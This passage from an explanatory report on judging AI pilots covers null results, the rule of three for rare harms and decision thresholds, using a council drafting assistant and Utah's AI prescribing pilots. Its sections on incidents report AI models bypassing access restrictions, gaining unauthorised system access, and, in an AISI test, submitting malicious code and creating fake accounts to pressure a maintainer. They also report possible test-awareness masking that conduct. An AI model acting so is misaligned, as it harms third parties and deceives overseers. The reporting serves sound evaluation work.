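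A council can reduce this problem by choosing pilot offices at random, or at least including one whose manager is doubtful. If only volunteers will take part, the council should record how they differ from other offices, for example in letters per week, computer systems and staff experience. It can then check whether offices with more letters saved more and, if so, expect smaller savings in offices with few.

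### When a short pilot misses the benefit

Willing sites make a pilot look too good, while a short pilot can make it look too bad, because people are slower while they learn. Suppose that in the first week the assistant costs the council's caseworkers 4 minutes a letter. They improve by 2 minutes a week until they save 4 minutes from the fifth week onwards:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
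|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per letter | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Over eight weeks the average saving is 1.5 minutes, so the council would reject an assistant that pays for itself once people know how to use it. A four-week pilot would have shown a loss of 1 minute. The J-curve in whole firms follows the same pattern more slowly.

Comparing the two groups week by week shows whether the effect is changing. Weekly figures are noisier than the average, so the council should decide in advance to compare, say, the first four weeks with the last four. An effect that is still rising at the end is a reason to extend the pilot, while one that has been flat for a month is a reason not to. Effects can also fall if people try a new tool out of curiosity and then return to old habits.

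Inexperience with the tools is a popular explanation for the slowdown in METR's first result, but the evidence for it is weak. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours that developers used Cursor, and developers who had used it before the trial slowed down by a similar amount. Kwa thinks inexperience partly explains why the developers misjudged their own speed. Denicola had little experience with AI agents but doubted that this mattered much, because they were easy to learn. Still, developers may need more than 50 hours to learn when not to use AI, which is a different skill from operating it.

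### How to discount an old result

Models do not improve at a steady rate or equally on all work, so a fixed rule, such as ignoring every result older than a year, is unreliable. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

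Higher benchmark scores are also a poor reason to discount an older result. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. A higher score might therefore mean more usable work, or only more work that passes the tests.

A better method is to find out why the old pilot's results were disappointing, sort the causes by what they depend on, and retest only the part that a new model could change.

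| What went wrong | What it depends on | Cheap retest |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts contained mistakes | Mostly the model | Run the new version on old cases and time the corrections |
| The system did not know local rules or records | Data access, and partly the model | Attach the missing rules to the old cases and run both versions |
| Work piled up at approval, or staff copied text between programs | Workflow | Keep the old version and change that step at one site |
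| Staff ignored the system or gained nothing from working faster | Incentives | Change targets or encouragement for a random half of the staff |
| Staff were still learning | Time | Let the original users continue for a month beside a control group |

Denicola's account of METR's early-2025 trial helps separate the problems a newer model could fix from those it could not. The AI agents got stuck in loops over simple jobs such as putting filenames in order, which is a fault in the model. They could not read web standards from a link, which a small extra tool could have fixed. They kept breaking the project's house style, and written rules might have helped, but Denicola judged that writing them would take too long for nine tasks. METR had developers work on one task at a time, while Denicola expected the largest gains from running many agents in parallel. A newer model would fix the loops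 and perhaps the style, but not the design of the trial.

#### A worked example

Suppose the council timed each stage of the work during its 2025 pilot of 100 caseworkers:

| Stage | Minutes without the assistant | Minutes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | 15 | 15 |
| Writing, or instructing the assistant | 20 | 4 |
| Correcting the draft | 0 | 12 |
| Entering the letter in the case system | 5 | 7 |
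| Total | 40 | 38 |

Only the 12 minutes of correction depend mainly on the model. Even if the new version wrote perfect drafts, the saving could rise from 2 minutes to at most 14, so a supplier could not keep a promise to halve the time. The 2 extra minutes in the case system come from copying text by hand, and the council could remove them without changing the model.

The council then runs a blind comparison of old and new drafts of 200 letters from the pilot, timing how long caseworkers take to make each draft fit to send. No caseworker should see the same letter twice. If correction now takes 7 minutes instead of 12, the estimated saving per letter rises from 2 minutes to 7.

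The new estimate includes the uncertainty of both the pilot and the retest. The pilot's margin was about 4 minutes either way. If the retest has a margin of 2 minutes, the combined margin is √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5, so the saving could plausibly be from 2.5 to 11.5 minutes. The council needs a saving of 4 minutes, so the retest justifies a new pilot but does not settle whether to buy. If correction time had fallen only to 11 minutes, the estimate would be 3 minutes, and the supplier's claim that the old result was out of date would have made very little difference.

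The caseworkers should judge the drafts by the standard they use for real letters. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a few of the tasks from its first trial, and the agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A retest that relied on the automatic tests would have greatly overstated the agent's performance. Retests like the council's also miss changes in behaviour, since people who trust the new drafts may check them less carefully.

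The method works only if the organisation has kept its old cases, drafts, instructions and timings. Suppliers withdraw old models, and then nobody can regenerate missing drafts. Saving all of this at the end of the pilot takes almost no effort.

### "The next model will fix it"

The claim that a newer model would do better is often true. Opus 4.6 was a recent model, and its successor nearly doubled people's speed on METR's research task. But a supplier can make the same claim after any failure.

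Software firms have already been through one upgrade, from AI assistants to AI agents. Chen and Stratton found that the older assistants raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 9% and the number of larger submissions for review by 5%, while agents raised them by 20% and 23%. But neither tool significantly increased the number of tasks that firms finished and put into use, and for agents the data rule out a gain larger than 12%. A manager who blamed weak models for the first disappointing result would have been right about the code, but would still have seen little extra finished work after the upgrade. Demirer's team found a similar gap between code and releases, but MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the team expects better AI to ease the human bottlenecks too.

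Current models also fall short on some ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities. A model below that standard can still help an employee, so the result is stronger evidence against replacing staff with AI than against using AI to assist them.

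Anyone who says the next model will fix a failed pilot should have to name the fault, the retest and the pass mark before that model arrives. For the council, that could be "correction time falls below 8 minutes on the saved letters". If the new model misses the mark, a later release would justify another try only if the supplier showed that it reduces that particular fault.

Good results also go out of date. A newer model may be cheaper and better on average but worse at the council's letters, or it may need different instructions. If a supplier replaces the model behind a successful pilot, the council should test the new model on the saved letters before staff start using it.

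## What a pilot without incidents shows about safety

If the council's pilot ends without a complaint about the drafting assistant, its managers will probably report that the assistant is safe. They would want evidence of time savings, though, and the council would turn the assistant down if the pilot showed none. Because the council goes ahead when a pilot fails to show harm, a weak test of harm makes adoption more likely.

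Serious harm is also harder to detect because it is rare. The council can record a time for every letter, but perhaps one letter in thousands discloses a tenant's medical history to a neighbour. Agweyu and colleagues cautioned that observing no difference in their Kenyan trial did not show equal safety.

### How much harm a clean record leaves possible

Suppose each letter has the same small probability, p, of containing a serious disclosure, and that the letters are independent. The chance that n letters in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

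(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound has its whole 5% error on one side because a rate can't be below zero.

In eight weeks, the 50 caseworkers with the assistant send about 12,000 letters. If none contains a serious disclosure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 4,000. Once all 100 caseworkers have the assistant, they will send about 132,000 letters a year, so there could be up to 33 serious disclosures a year even though the pilot had none. That is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero.

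The last column of the table shows how often a pilot would catch a harm that strikes one case in 1,000.

| Cases with no event | Highest plausible rate | Chance of at least one event if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost 100% |

A single event raises the upper bound on the event rate less than managers tend to think, from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n. Two events raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n.

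### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot covers only adults, excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and ends on 5 October 2027. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

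Oversight loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

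To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology gives different review intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews in the third.

If none of the 100 patients in a pilot has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. If 10,000 people later used the app, those rates would mean up to 300 and 60 serious events, respectively.

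The 3% bound applies to the AI with two physicians checking it, not to the AI alone, because the physicians can stop a bad prescription in the first stage. Only patients in the second stage get what the AI alone decided. If the 500 patients include the first 100, the second stage has 400, and the bound would be 0.75% if none of them had an incident.

For the first stage, the physicians' corrections are better evidence about the AI than the patients' health is. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. But if physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. The rate also counts a disagreement over two equally good creams the same as one where the AI chose a cream containing something the patient is allergic to.

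Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, handled this better. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that reviewers score each disagreement between the AI and a physician for risk. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that incidents were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they find no incidents in a class, the upper bound on its incident rate is about 1.2%. Counting by class is sensible because a clean record with one drug is weak evidence about another.

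In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That review was a good reason to think patients were safe at the time, but it was no evidence about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing every renewal.

The staged design still has merit because it exposes few people while there is little evidence, and because Nolla chose a condition that it calls well understood and low risk. A possible 0.6% rate of serious events would be alarming for a blood thinner, but the worst likely outcomes of an acne cream are milder, and many would clear up when the patient stopped using it.

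### Events that nobody notices

The rule of three counts events that happened, while a pilot report counts events that somebody noticed. If people notice only a fraction d of events, the rate of noticed events is p × d. The rule limits that rate to 3 ÷ n, so the bound on the true rate becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

If one in ten tenants who receive a neighbour's medical details complains, 12,000 letters without a complaint rule out only disclosure rates above 0.25%, rather than 0.025%. The worst case for a full year then rises from 33 disclosures to 330.

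In Utah's third stage, d is only 0.1 for a wrong treatment that the patient doesn't report, because a physician has a 10% chance of reviewing the case. After 1,000 patients with no problems in the sample, the bound on such errors is 3 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1), or 3%, the same as after the first 100 patients. For side effects that patients do report, d is much higher because a physician reviews every one.

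How much a lack of incidents shows also depends on who is monitoring, since a company that finds no problems may not have looked hard. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring its own system, although a serious adverse event would stop it from moving to the next stage. The agreement helps by allowing outside auditors and barring Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

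#### Incidents that took months to find

Software logs don't guarantee that anyone notices an event. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and in others it submitted a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal and notified each agency, but the report covers only the cases it had identified so far.

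A search for incidents can miss some of the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns more serious events, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

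The wider scan is reassuring, but less than its size suggests, because it was tested on only four known incidents. It found all four, but a method that catches only 47% of incidents would do the same about 5% of the time.

The fourth incident also went unnoticed from January to August. A pilot's results leave out incidents that surface after it ends. If the council's pilot lasted eight weeks and errors took two months to surface, its final report would record almost none of them. The council could publish the report on time and then check again three months later for problems that began during the pilot.

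An organisation can measure d directly by planting errors. The council could slip 20 drafts with deliberate disclosures into the approval queue, with a safeguard against sending them, and count how many the managers catch. If they catch 12, d is about 0.6, but with so few drafts it could be as low as 0.36, and a cautious analyst would use the lower figure. This test covers only the checks before sending, so the council would have to audit a sample of sent letters to learn how many recipients complain.

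### Cases that fail together

The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent. They may not be when one model handles every patient, because a flaw in the model affects every patient whose case triggers it, whereas a careless doctor in a clinic of 50 harms only their own patients.

If patients arrive at random, and neither the model nor the mix of patients changes, the rule still gives a fair bound for that model. It fails when one cause can affect many cases at once, such as a faulty update or a mistake in the list of approved treatments. Consider two systems that each serve 10,000 patients a year and harm an average of ten. The first harms patients independently, at a rate of 0.1%. The second is harmless in most years, but has a 1% chance each year of a bad update that harms 1,000 people. A pilot of the first system with 500 patients has a 39% chance of including at least one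 harmed patient. Even if a pilot of the second system ran for a year, it would have about a 1% chance of including a bad update.

Adding more patients to a pilot would reveal little about failures that affect many patients at once, such as those caused by a faulty update. To learn how often updates go wrong, an organisation has to observe many updates, and a pilot that treats 500 patients under a single version includes none. Testing each new version on saved cases before release and being able to switch the system off quickly protect patients better than a longer record without incidents would.

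Clustering also weakens the evidence. Each of the council's 50 caseworkers wrote about 240 of the 12,000 letters. If the correlation between letters by the same caseworker, ρ, is only 0.01, the design effect is 3.4. The letters then provide roughly as much evidence as 3,500 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.025% to about 0.085%.

A pilot with no incidents overall can also provide little evidence about safety for a particular group. Nolla's app assesses acne from scans of the patient's face. If only 25 of the first 500 patients had very dark skin, the upper bound on their rate of harm would be about 12%, even if no patient in the pilot was harmed.

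### Showing that a system is no worse

Work done without AI also causes harm, as when caseworkers send letters to the wrong address or doctors miss allergies. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts think AI prescribers should meet rigorous standards comparable to those for human doctors.

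A non-inferiority test makes that comparison. Before the pilot, managers set a margin, which is the largest increase in harm they would accept in return for the system's benefits. The system passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in harm is below the margin. This is one half of an equivalence test, and the other half isn't needed because it only rules out the system being much safer.

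Suppose 2% of the council's letters contain a serious error without the assistant, and managers would accept an increase of up to 1 percentage point. Using the rule of thumb for sample size with this margin in place of the effect, each group needs about 3,100 letters (16 × 0.0196 ÷ 0.01²), or more if letters cluster by caseworker. If the control group makes 62 serious errors in 3,100 letters and the group with the assistant makes 80, the difference is 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 points fewer errors to 1.3 points more.

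The assistant fails the non-inferiority test because an increase in errors of more than 1 point is still plausible. It would be careless to report this null result only as "no significant increase in errors". If the assistant's group had made 65 errors, the interval would have ended at 0.8 points and the assistant would have passed.

Managers should set a tighter margin for more serious harms, although that takes far more letters. They should also keep comparing new versions with the original way of working. If the council tested each version only against the one before, five versions could each add almost 1 percentage point to the error rate and still pass, raising it from 2% to nearly 7%.

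Utah's acne pilot has no comparison group of patients who see a doctor as usual, so it can't show that the AI is no worse than a doctor. The closest substitute is its 95% agreement target, which could be more informative if two physicians independently reviewed each case. An AI that agrees with the physicians 95% of the time is about as consistent as a second physician if they agree with each other 94% of the time, but looks poor if they agree 99% of the time. Even then, agreement shows only that the AI prescribes as physicians would, and its patients could still do worse.

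### A serious failure under unusual conditions

Sometimes a system does something alarming in a test that looks nothing like its normal use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

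AISI had left the internet open and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI as accepting that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the safeguards AISI disabled are ones Anthropic deploys with models on general release.

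Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, with an interval from about 11% to 35%. One of the other 79 runs did. The 21% is a rate for one model on one task in that setting, so it doesn't mean that one in five uses of Mythos 5 leads to an attack. It would also be wrong to dismiss the result because the filters were off.

#### Whether the failure could happen in ordinary use

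A buyer can compare its operating conditions with the test's. The council's drafting assistant can't browse the internet or create accounts, so it could not repeat this failure. An agent that works for hours with a web browser and a company's passwords shares more of the test's conditions, even with its filters on.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but this does not show that it would behave well if it knew they were real. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results,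 though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, a test without attacks is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where the model has no test to recognise. This is less of a problem for a pilot in real work, although its users may watch the system more closely than later users will.

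#### What one event can prove

A single event disproves the claim that a system would never do something, but it leaves the rate very uncertain. If one patient in 500 has a serious reaction, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, a more than 200-fold range. The total number of runs is often unknown too, because only the event made the news.

The event is more useful as a starting point for measurement. Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science Blog that once researchers have a concrete failure, they can measure similar ones and build safeguards against them. A buyer worried by the AISI test could ask the supplier to repeat the scenario in a sealed simulation, restoring one normal condition at a time and counting the failures under each. If 43 runs with the filters back on produced no attacks, the attack rate in that scenario could still be up to about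 7%.

Decision-makers don't always need to know how often a harm would occur. If the possible harm is severe and the organisation can't reliably block it, knowing that it can happen may be enough reason to wait. Developers such as OpenAI have held back models after safety tests. If a simple restriction blocks the harm, such as removing an agent's access to the open internet, the organisation can impose the restriction and check that it holds.

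## Deciding whether to scale, repeat, change or withdraw

When a pilot ends, managers can scale the system up, repeat the pilot, change the system or the work around it, or withdraw it. A null result is compatible with all four. In the council's pilot, caseworkers with the drafting assistant saved 2 minutes a letter, with an interval from 2 minutes lost to 6 minutes saved. One manager could use that result to argue for a bigger pilot and another to argue for cancelling the licence. To resolve the disagreement, they need to work out how much the result should change their minds and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

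### How far a null result should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose 200 AI tools each go through one pilot, and half of them give a worthwhile gain while the other half give none. Before the results come in, a buyer who picks a tool at random has a 50% chance of picking a good one.

If 100 of 200 piloted tools are good and every pilot has 30% power, 70 of the good tools will produce a null result. So will 95 of the 100 useless ones, since 5 will look significant by chance. A tool with a null result therefore still has a 42% chance of being good (70 in 165). If every pilot has 90% power, only 10 good tools produce a null result, and the chance falls to about 10% (10 in 105).

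The same calculation works for any starting belief if the buyer uses odds (the probability that the tool is good divided by the probability that it isn't):

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − power) ÷ 0.95

| Chance of a worthwhile gain before the pilot | After a null result, 30% power | After a null result, 52% power | After a null result, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 11% | 3% |
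| 50% | 42% | 34% | 10% |
| 80% | 75% | 67% | 30% |

If one manager initially puts the chance of a worthwhile gain at 20% and another puts it at 80%, they will still disagree after a null result from the weakest pilot. After a null result from the strongest pilot, neither should think a worthwhile gain more likely than not. About seven independent null results at 30% power lower a 50% chance as far as one null result at 90% power does.

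This formula uses only the fact that the result was null and ignores the estimate and its standard error. Suppose the council's managers think the assistant is equally likely to save 6 minutes a letter or nothing. The pilot had 85% power to detect a 6-minute saving, so the formula lowers the probability of that saving from 50% to 14%. But the measured saving was 2 minutes with a standard error of 2, which is one standard error from zero and two from 6 minutes. The normal curve is 0.22 times as high at two standard errors as at one, so the odds of a 6-minute saving fall from 1 to 0.22, which is a probability of 18%.

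The difference is small here but can be large. A measured saving of 3.5 minutes would also have been a null result, but it would have raised the probability to 68%, so managers who treat every null result as bad news would have misread it.

Real savings can take any value, so an analyst can spread the starting belief over a range instead of two points. Choosing that belief is harder, because nobody has a reliable success rate for similar pilots. Managers can write down their estimates before the pilot, then check whether the decision changes under a more hopeful or more sceptical one.

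### How sure a buyer needs to be

A 95% confidence level is a convention for reporting results, and it takes no account of what a mistake would cost. If p is the chance that a tool works, buying it makes sense when p × gain is larger than (1 − p) × loss, which means when:

p > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

The council sends about 132,000 letters a year, so saving 1 minute on each would free 2,200 hours. Suppose that time is worth £40,000. The licence pays for itself if the assistant saves 4 minutes a letter, so it costs £160,000 a year. If the assistant saves 6 minutes, the council gains £80,000 a year, and if it saves nothing, the council loses £160,000. The council should buy the licence only if the chance of the 6-minute saving is above 160 ÷ 240, or 67%, and after the pilot that chance was 18%.

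The claims office needs far less proof because a 0.5% gain in output covers the cost of its licence. If its tool either raises output by 5% or does nothing, the possible gain is nine times the possible loss, so the tool is worth keeping if the chance that it works is above 10%. Its pilot of 100 people had only a 13% chance of detecting a 5% gain, so a null result would lower a 50% chance that the tool works to only about 48%. The office should keep the tool unless it has evidence of harm.

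A dangerous tool needs much stronger evidence. Suppose that if the council's assistant fails, it also sends tenants' medical details to strangers, which costs £640,000 in compensation and repairs. The possible loss rises to £800,000 and the threshold to 91%.

Being able to cancel lowers the threshold because it limits the loss. If the council could drop the licence after three months, a useless assistant would cost it £40,000 instead of £160,000, and it should buy at any probability above 33%. The lower threshold applies only if the council can tell within three months whether the assistant is saving time. Cancelling also doesn't undo every loss. The council can't recall a letter that disclosed someone's illness, and if it has dismissed the staff who did the work, it may not get them back.

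### When another pilot is worth its cost

A second pilot is worth paying for only if one of its possible results would change the decision. At the moment the council would not buy the assistant, and if the assistant really does save 6 minutes, that decision forgoes £80,000 a year. There is an 18% chance that it does, so knowing for certain would be worth about £14,400 for each year of the licence, or about £43,000 over three years. The council should not pay more than that for a second pilot, however well designed.

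A repeat would cost about £22,000 if eight weeks of licences for 50 people cost £12,000 and staff time costs £10,000. Analysts could use the timings from the first pilot to adjust for how fast each person works. If the adjustment removed 64% of the variance, the standard error would fall from 2 minutes to 1.2, enough to distinguish a 6-minute saving from none almost every time. The second pilot is therefore worth its price, but it would not be if managers had put the chance of a 6-minute saving at 5%, or if the supplier were about to replace the model, so that the result would only be useful for a year.

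The council should first reanalyse the pilot data it already has. If it recorded how fast each person worked before the pilot, the same adjustment might narrow the interval with a few days' work.

The value of a pilot grows with the number of people its result will affect, while its cost depends mostly on the size of the effect it needs to detect. One council would struggle to justify spending £200,000 on a trial of an assistant for 100 people, but fifty councils could share the cost. This makes it easier to understand why the Kenyan team decided not to extend its trial of AI Consult to about 139,000 patients. The model costs about 4 cents a patient, so one clinic chain could lose little by using it, and a larger trial might not have changed its decision. A health ministry planning to put the tool in every clinic in a country would have more reason to pay for a larger trial, especially to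 look for rare harms.

Repeating a pilot until it succeeds can make a useless tool look effective. If an organisation tests such a tool five times, it has a 12% chance of at least one statistically significant gain. Managers should therefore combine the results of all the pilots instead of relying on the latest.

### Thresholds written before the pilot

Clinical researchers who run a pilot before a larger trial often divide the progression criteria for each measure into three zones. "Go" means they can proceed to the trial, "amend" means they can proceed if they fix a particular problem, and "stop" means the trial isn't feasible as planned. They may also call the zones green, amber and red.

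For the council, the criteria might look like this:

| Measure | Stop | Amend | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers who use the assistant in an average week | Under 30% | 30% to 60% | Over 60% |
| Letters with a usable time record | Under 70% | 70% to 90% | Over 90% |
| Drafts that caseworkers discard and rewrite | Over 40% | 15% to 40% | Under 15% |
| Serious disclosures | One reaches a recipient | Managers catch one before sending | None found |

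These measures leave out time saved because a small pilot estimates it poorly. If the pilot is big enough to measure time saved, the organisers should add a criterion for it, based on the whole interval around the estimate and not just the estimate.

The amend zone is useful because small samples are noisy. If 60% of all caseworkers would use the assistant, a pilot of 50 would record a figure below 60% nearly half the time. With a single pass mark, the council might abandon a workable tool because of who happened to be in the pilot. But organisers can also use an amend zone to avoid stopping. To prevent this, they should name the fault and the person who will fix it, set a date for checking again, and allow only one or two attempts.

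Writing the criteria first helps prevent a common mistake, which is to continue because of what the organisation has already spent. The council can't recover the cost of its first pilot whatever it does next, so the calculations above leave that cost out. A manager who has spent a year defending the project will find this hard to accept, but will find it easier to keep to a threshold they signed before the year began.

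A supplier may lower the threshold for success, for example by promising to save 12 minutes a letter and later calling a saving of 4 minutes a success. Organisers sometimes have good reason to change a threshold, such as a fall in the licence price during the pilot. They should record the change, the reason and the date, and report the result against both the old and new thresholds.

Managers should check for harm throughout the pilot and be ready to stop at any time, but test for benefit only once, at the end. If they tested for benefit every week for eight weeks and stopped at the first significant result, they would find a benefit from a useless tool more than three times as often as the intended 5%, unless they used a method that allows for repeated testing.

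### A table for the decision

The next table combines the evidence on benefit and harm. The rows show where the confidence interval for the benefit lies relative to the smallest effect that matters, which for the council is 4 minutes a letter. The columns show where the interval for the increase in harm lies relative to the margin managers have set. Harm is unclear when that interval includes values on both sides of the margin.

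| Benefit | Harm within the margin | Harm unclear | Harm beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole interval above the smallest effect that matters | Scale in stages | Scale only where people check every output, and keep measuring harm | Withdraw, or change the system and pilot it again |
| Interval includes the smallest effect that matters | Keep it if it is cheap and reversible. Otherwise repeat the pilot if a repeat is worth its cost | Don't expand. Repeat with a design that also measures harm | Withdraw |
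| Whole interval below the smallest effect that matters | Withdraw, or change the system if someone can name the fault | Withdraw | Withdraw and warn other users |

The council's pilot of 100 caseworkers belongs in the middle cell. It received no complaints, but by the rule of three, 12,000 letters are too few to rule out a rate of one serious disclosure per 4,000. Most small pilots without a reported incident belong in the same column, although their managers will usually want to put them in the first column. The group of councils that tested 2,500 caseworkers belongs in the bottom row, so it can withdraw without spending more on measuring harm.

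The columns matter even when the benefit looks large. Hughes reported that the share of calls going straight to triage nurses at Duke Cancer Institute fell by nearly two-thirds. That is a benefit only if the callers who needed a nurse still reached one quickly. If the agent handled some urgent calls itself, the same figure would partly measure harm.

### Why Nebraska stopped at 80%

Cancer registry staff read medical records and enter details of each case into a database. Nebraska Medicine piloted a tool for this work, but its accuracy peaked at close to 80%, according to Bruce, and the health system ended the pilot.

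Whether 80% accuracy is good enough depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a staff member needs 10 minutes to process a record by hand. With the tool, they have to check every record, since they don't know which ones are wrong, and then redo the wrong fifth by hand. If checking takes 6 minutes, the average is 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 8 minutes a record, which saves 2 minutes. If checking takes 8 minutes, the tool saves nothing. At 80% accuracy, the tool saves time only if checking a record takes less than 80% as long as processing it by hand.

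The figure may also be ambiguous. If it is the share of individual details the tool gets right, and each record has ten unrelated details, only about 11% of records would be completely correct.

"Topped out" is the most important part of the report. A tool that stops improving at 80% despite its developers' efforts belongs in the stop zone, unless someone has a new approach. If it reached 80% in its first month and is still improving every week, it belongs in the amend zone.

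Nebraska Medicine also seems well placed to abandon projects. Michael Hasselberg, its chief transformation and digital officer, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How Nebraska Medicine is using AI to build instead of buy* that generative AI had removed the need to train models and label data from scratch. If Nebraska Medicine built the registry tool itself, it probably spent less on it than it would have a few years ago. Its team scores potential projects on strategic alignment, safety, speed and return on investment, according to This Week Health. An organisation can also use scores like these to decide when to stop a project, by scoring it again with the pilot's results.

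The decision doesn't show that AI can't do registry work. British Columbia's cancer registry designed a text-processing system in early 2021 and piloted it from September to November 2022. According to BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research*, the team trained it on two years of data already checked by human registrars, and studied its errors. Registry staff understood how it reached its decisions, and putting it into use took relatively little time. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws on several projects at the same registry, recommends defining a problem by the organisation's goal and not by technical accuracy alone. For the same reason, minutes saved per record would be a better criterion than 80% or 90% accuracy.

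In July 2025, researchers at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, reported that their AI system extracted information from free-text records with near-perfect accuracy (*UTSW builds AI-driven system to improve data collection*, 2025). They built the system to prepare data for research, and Nebraska's records and definitions may be harder. But their result makes it more likely that a newer system would work, so a retest on the pilot's own records is more worthwhile.

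### Schools that decided without a result

In September 2026, *Education Week* reported that New York City had banned students from using generative AI in elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*). Neither city had good evidence that AI tools harm its students, and Miami-Dade, which gave its high school students Gemini, had no better evidence that they help.

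All three decisions therefore start from the middle cell of the table, where the benefit and the harm are both unclear. New York and Los Angeles followed the first half of its advice by not expanding. A district can defend this if it thinks harm would be hard to undo. A district that gives a lost year of learning three times the weight of a gained year should want to be at least 75% sure that a tool helps, and the few studies that apply to American schools can't justify that confidence. The case for restriction is weaker for older students, who can more easily catch up and will probably use chatbots at home anyway.

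The second half of the advice is to run a better pilot. A district needs both users and a control group, which it won't have if it bans every tool in every school or gives a tool to every student. Los Angeles could let a randomly chosen set of schools use one tool for a year and compare their results with the other schools' results. Miami-Dade could have started half its high schools a term later.

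A blanket ban also treats different tools alike. In the Turkish experiment, students did worse on a later test after using a tutor that gave away answers, but not after using one that guided them. Districts also cannot rely on evidence from before a product had AI. Accelerate cites an observation by EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, that such evidence rarely transfers to newly added AI features.

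### A more capable model that failed its safety tests

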